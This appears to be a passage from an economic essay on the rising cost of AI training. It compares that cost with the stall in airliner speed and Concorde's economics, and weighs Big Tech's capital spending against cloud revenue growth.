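Replacing web text with newly written text would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Tasks with checkable answers are affordable because a person writes each task once and the model generates all the attempts.

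| What developers buy | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website to practise on | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 |

The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, and the lawyer's rate from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Barber and Denain collected the others and found that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. Private data is also expensive. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of what a user did in an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of someone's work.

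Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* compares the price of a task with the cost of the compute used to train on it. If a training run makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the compute for that task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. By these figures, a $2,000 task costs less than the compute. However, Mechanize has an interest in making expensive tasks look worthwhile, and developers' own costs are probably lower than $15 per million tokens.

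Total spending on data is much smaller than spending on compute. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from model developers, and about two thirds of it went to the professionals. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025, which is about 2.5% of its current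 annual rate for compute.

Investors expect data spending to keep growing. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 18,797 tasks that make up American jobs and finds that public tests of AI agents cover only 924 of them, or 5%. Buying 1,000 training tasks for each of the others would cost a developer $3.6 to $36 billion, at $200 to $2,000 per training task. The largest developers could pay that over several years, though the upper figure is close to the cost of a year of Anthropic's compute.

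Developers can therefore now buy more training data wherever someone can write a reliable check of a model's work. The supply of public text still limits pre-training, but models have kept improving as developers moved towards other sources. The price of data will probably rise, because harder tasks take more of an expert's time. Quality is already a tighter limit than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them is hard, and Huxiu reports that developers have begun to measure what each purchase adds and to blacklist suppliers of poor data.

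Money helps least when results take years to arrive. A program can grade a bug fix in seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts in a day. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of new drugs, which AI may discover faster but which still have to go through years of clinical trials. A model learning from those trials would get very few graded attempts in a decade, however much its developer spent.

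## The rising cost of each advance compared with air transport

Engineers knew how to make airliners faster long after 1960, but passengers would not pay what the extra speed cost. AI could stall in the same way, because most of the recent growth in training compute has come from developers rapidly increasing their spending.

### Why airliners stopped getting faster

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, the Lockheed Constellation of the mid-1940s at about 550, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 885. Nearly all airliners since then have cruised within a few percent of the 707's speed.

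Airliners cruise below the speed of sound because drag rises steeply near it. Air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of a wing, so part of the flow becomes supersonic while the aircraft is still slower than sound. Shock waves form there and waste energy. Swept-back wings delay the problem, but only up to about 85% of the speed of sound.

In level flight, lift equals weight, so

drag = weight / lift-to-drag ratio

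and the work needed for each kilometre is proportional to drag. A Boeing 747 has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17, while Concorde's was about 7 at twice the speed of sound. Each tonne of Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust. Its engines were unusually efficient at that speed, which made up for part of the difference.

Airlines turned down much smaller increases in speed too. Convair designed its 990, which entered service in 1962, to fly slightly faster than the Boeing 707, but sold only 37. In 2001, Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown 15 to 20% faster than other jets. Airlines preferred an aircraft of normal speed that burned about 20% less fuel, so Boeing cancelled the Sonic Cruiser and built the 787.

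### What Concorde cost

Britain and France expected to spend about £160 million over eight years to develop Concorde. According to EBSCO, they had spent a little over £1 billion by the end of 1975, partly because of inflation, and the aircraft had not carried a paying passenger. *Concorde History* puts the cost of building the 16 production aircraft at £654 million, of which the two governments recovered £278 million from sales. Only 14 entered service. No airline would buy the last five, so the governments sold them to British Airways and Air France for a token pound or franc.

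Concorde burned about 70 tonnes of fuel between London and New York and carried about 100 passengers. An early 747 needed roughly 80 tonnes for the same trip but carried more than 350 people. Concorde therefore used about three times as much fuel per passenger.

Concorde's extra fuel use mattered less when the governments planned the aircraft, because fuel then made up under 10% of airline costs. Travel Radar reports that in 1972 an hour of flying cost $3,800 in Concorde and $1,835 in a 707. Since Concorde took about half as long, a trip cost roughly the same, but that cost was spread over fewer seats. Fuel prices then rose almost tenfold in a decade. Suppose an ordinary seat had cost $100 before the rise, including $10 for fuel. Concorde's extra fuel would have added $20. After the rise, the ordinary seat would have cost $190, and Concorde's extra fuel would have added $200.

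Concorde also lost most of its possible routes. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. According to Hodder Education Magazines, the restrictions also kept Concorde from reaching its best fuel efficiency. In June 2025, an executive order told the Federal Aviation Administration to replace the American ban with noise limits. The change could open routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but supersonic aircraft would still have much higher drag than subsonic ones.

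### What an hour is worth

A faster flight is worth the extra fare if the passenger values the time saved more than the money. In 1983, according to Travel Radar, a return ticket between London and New York cost £2,399 on Concorde and £1,986 in ordinary first class. Concorde saved about seven hours on the round trip, so someone switching from first class paid about £59 for each hour saved. Someone switching from economy, which cost a few hundred pounds, paid nearly £300 for each hour saved. The average British worker earned less than £5 an hour at the time.

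Each further doubling of aircraft speed saves passengers less time. At 330 kilometres per hour, the 5,550-kilometre flight from London to New York takes about 17 hours. Doubling the speed saves about 8.4 hours, doubling it again saves 4.2, and a third doubling saves 2.1. Faster aircraft don't shorten the time spent at the airport. Extra speed became more expensive even though passengers gained less from it.

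The 2010 paper *Economic Supersonic Transport* finds that flying at three times the speed of sound could be up to 40% cheaper overall than subsonic flight if passengers' time is counted as a cost of travel. Time should count, and a faster aircraft can also make more trips. But airlines can charge for saved time only if passengers value it enough, and too few did to support a large fleet of Concordes.

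### Chip factories got more expensive too

The cost of advancing chips also rose exponentially. Under Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises 19% a year, but the measured rate is only 11%. Over 35 years, the cost would rise about 430-fold at Rock's rate and 39-fold at the measured one, while the industry's revenue grew about 80-fold, according to Moore's figures.

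At the measured rate, revenue easily kept up with factory costs. At Rock's rate, a factory would have taken five times as large a share of the industry's revenue by the end of the period, but the industry could still have afforded it if fewer companies built one. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory did fall sharply. Unlike Concorde, a new chip factory also made chips cheaper, which brought in more buyers.

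### How much of AI's growth is bought

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Dividing the two gives 1.43, the yearly gain in compute per dollar. Because growth rates multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes:

- Higher spending contributes ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 78%.
- Cheaper computing contributes ln 1.43 / ln 5, or 22%.

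These shares are approximate because the estimates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the best estimate of chip price-performance, 1.49-fold a year, starts in 2023. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is four- to sixfold a year, which would put the share from cheaper chips at 22 to 29%. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that training costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Over five years, costs rise 80-fold at that rate and 525-fold at the newer rate.

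An Epoch AI analysis of models since 2018 breaks down the growth in compute differently.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Growth from longer runs will soon end. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a date by which a model must be ready. If it trains for L years, it has to choose its chips and methods L years before that date. With the two improving at a combined rate r, the useful work it gets done is proportional to

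L × e^(−r × L)

which is highest when L = 1/r. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, r is ln (1.49 × 3), or 1.5, so the best length is about eight months. A developer that trains for longer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy chips even faster to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

### When the bill becomes too large

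Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but the figures for a typical AI chip allow a rough estimate for 2026:

1. If the trend has held, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. An Nvidia B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip does 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour.
3. The run therefore takes about 1.5 billion chip-hours.
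4. At $2.06 an hour for the chip, its electricity and everything around it, the run costs about $3 billion.

Such a run is physically possible. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data center by computing capacity, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. It could complete the run in a little over three months. The cost excludes failed experiments and staff. It could be half as much with 8-bit arithmetic, or three times as much at November 2026 rents.

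The table shows when the cost of one run would pass two limits if it starts at $3 billion in late 2026. The first limit is the roughly $730 billion that the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to invest in 2026, and the second is 3% of world output, or about $3.6 trillion.

| Yearly growth in training cost | Passes $730 billion | Passes 3% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2031 | 2032 |
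| 2.4-fold | 2033 | 2035 |

If the true starting cost is three times higher or lower than the figure used, the dates in the top row move by less than a year.

In practice, the limit would come sooner, because someone has to buy the chips before training starts. Finishing the 2026 run in three months takes about 700,000 B200s. At $40,000 per chip, plus the same amount for servers, networks and buildings, the total is about $56 billion. If that total also grew 3.5-fold a year, it would pass $730 billion by the end of 2028. The owner could use the chips for other work afterwards, but would still have to raise the money first. Growth in training costs will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030, unless AI starts to earn far more than it does now.

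### What the industry is spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their 2026 plans total $720 to $740 billion, an increase of almost 80%. Most of the money is for AI, but Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites, and the companies account for leases differently.

| Company | Investment, July to September 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Free cash flow |
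|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the quarter |

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital investment. Amazon (2026) reports its free cash flow in its third-quarter results. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives the company's investment plan, which is up from $128 billion in 2025. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026, in Chinese) gives its quarterly investment and reports that Amazon expects to invest significantly more in 2027. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Microsoft's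 investment figure comes from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026, in Chinese). For Meta, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the quarterly investment, and *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its other figures.

These companies are still very profitable, but they increasingly need outside money. Alphabet (2026) raised $49.6 billion by issuing stock in June, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. A year earlier, it was buying back its own shares. Meta (2026) had $83.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of June.

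The companies have also promised large sums for later years. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, finds $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, some extending past 2031. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed a combined total of more than $3 trillion. Some of that total is unrelated to AI, and it includes leases of up to 30 years, so the companies do not have to pay it all soon.

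The leading model developers earn much less. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its revenue thus grew a little over threefold a year, almost as fast as training costs.

### The case that spending must slow

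Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets". Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported higher revenue and spending, although it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Customers' spending has slowed, and Phillips expects rising borrowing costs and opposition to construction to make AI more expensive to provide.

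Reported profits also don't yet reflect most of the spending. When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's useful life as depreciation. According to Rijo, Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment in the third quarter, against investment of $51.4 billion. If it kept investing at that rate, depreciation would eventually catch up and add about $43 billion a quarter to its costs, which is more than its entire operating income of $40.6 billion. Alphabet would therefore need much more revenue to keep its current profits, even if investment stayed at that level.

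Higher costs have already reduced Meta's profits. Meta (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 26%, but costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37%. Unlike the other three companies, Meta has no large cloud business that rents out its computers, so most of its return has to come from advertising.

Some of the money circulates within the industry. Amazon lists Meta and OpenAI among customers with new cloud agreements, and it owns part of Anthropic. If investors stopped funding model developers, cloud companies could lose revenue and the value of their investments at the same time.

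### The case that revenue can catch up

The main counterevidence is that cloud revenue is rising very quickly. The next table combines Amazon's results with those for Microsoft's Azure (from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026, in Chinese) and Google Cloud (from Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026).

| Cloud business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth in a year | Yearly revenue added |
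|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46 billion | 39% | $52 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33 billion | 48% | $43 billion |
| Google Cloud | $31 billion | About 100% | $62 billion |

Together, these businesses earn about $157 billion more a year than they did 12 months earlier. The three companies plan to invest about $590 billion in 2026. Suppose three quarters of that goes to chips and servers that last five years, the rest goes to buildings that last 20, and investors want a return of 8% a year. The investment would then cost about $143 billion in its first year.

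Another year of similar growth would therefore roughly cover that cost, but leave little for electricity and staff. But the added revenue came mostly from equipment bought earlier, when budgets were smaller, so the larger 2026 investment may bring in more. Some of the revenue growth is unrelated to AI.

Amazon expects its cloud revenue to keep growing, by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and has a reported backlog of $578 billion in orders. D'Innocenzio quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that customers are "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Jassy has an interest in defending the spending, but signed orders are stronger evidence than a forecast, as long as the customers can pay.

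AI's potential market is also much larger than Concorde's. A faster aircraft could save a passenger at most the seven or so hours of an ordinary flight. AI that can do paid work competes for wages, which make up roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. The best model already matches or beats professionals on about two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. As AI becomes able to complete longer tasks, it can also do work that it couldn't do before, so a further gain need not be worth less than the last.

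Developers would collect only a small part of those wages, however. If AI did 10% of the world's paid work at a tenth of what that work costs now, customers would pay $600 billion for it and keep most of the benefit. That is less than the four companies are investing in 2026 alone.

Revenue could well catch up with today's level of investment, but it could not support the present growth in investment for long. If the four companies' investment kept rising by almost 80% a year, it would reach 3% of world output before the end of 2029. The companies can also slow their investment fairly quickly. About 75% of Microsoft's investment now goes into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Microsoft has to replace that equipment sooner, but it can first see how much customers are paying.

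### If spending stopped growing

The total computing power of AI chips would keep growing even if spending on them stopped rising. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year provide about 60% of the computing power of all AI chips ever sold. If spending then stayed constant but performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the total would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Annual growth would gradually slow toward 1.49-fold, or less once owners began retiring many old chips.

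Growth in the compute used for frontier training runs would slow more abruptly. With a constant budget, it would be 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the rest of the progress would have to come from algorithms. The table converts the combined growth from compute and algorithms into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the assumption that equal percentage increases in effective compute add equal numbers of points. The highest score on the index now rises 14 points a year.

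| Algorithmic progress after the freeze | Effective compute now | Effective compute after the freeze | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at threefold a year | 15-fold a year | 4.5-fold a year | 8 |
| Continues at tenfold a year | 50-fold a year | 15-fold a year | 10 |
| Slows from threefold to 1.2-fold a year | 15-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | 3 |

In the slow case, a frozen budget would keep the number of researchers the same, and experimental compute would grow only 1.49-fold. If the two matter equally, research effort would grow by the square root of 1.49, or 1.2-fold. Efficiency would grow at the same rate if it kept pace with research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues assume it does now. AI that could replace researchers cheaply would raise this figure. But chip makers need enough sales to develop the next generation of cheaper chips, so a long freeze could also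 slow the growth in compute.

Even in the slow case, effective compute would grow faster than the number of components on a chip did under Moore's law. But a gain in capability that now takes one year would take more than four.

Air transport kept improving after airliners stopped getting faster. Newer jets burn far less fuel per passenger than the 707 did, and fares have fallen greatly after adjusting for inflation. Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960 and carry about 5 billion a year now. If training budgets stopped growing, AI developers could likewise concentrate on making existing abilities cheaper and more reliable. Many more people could then use them, even if the best models improved slowly.
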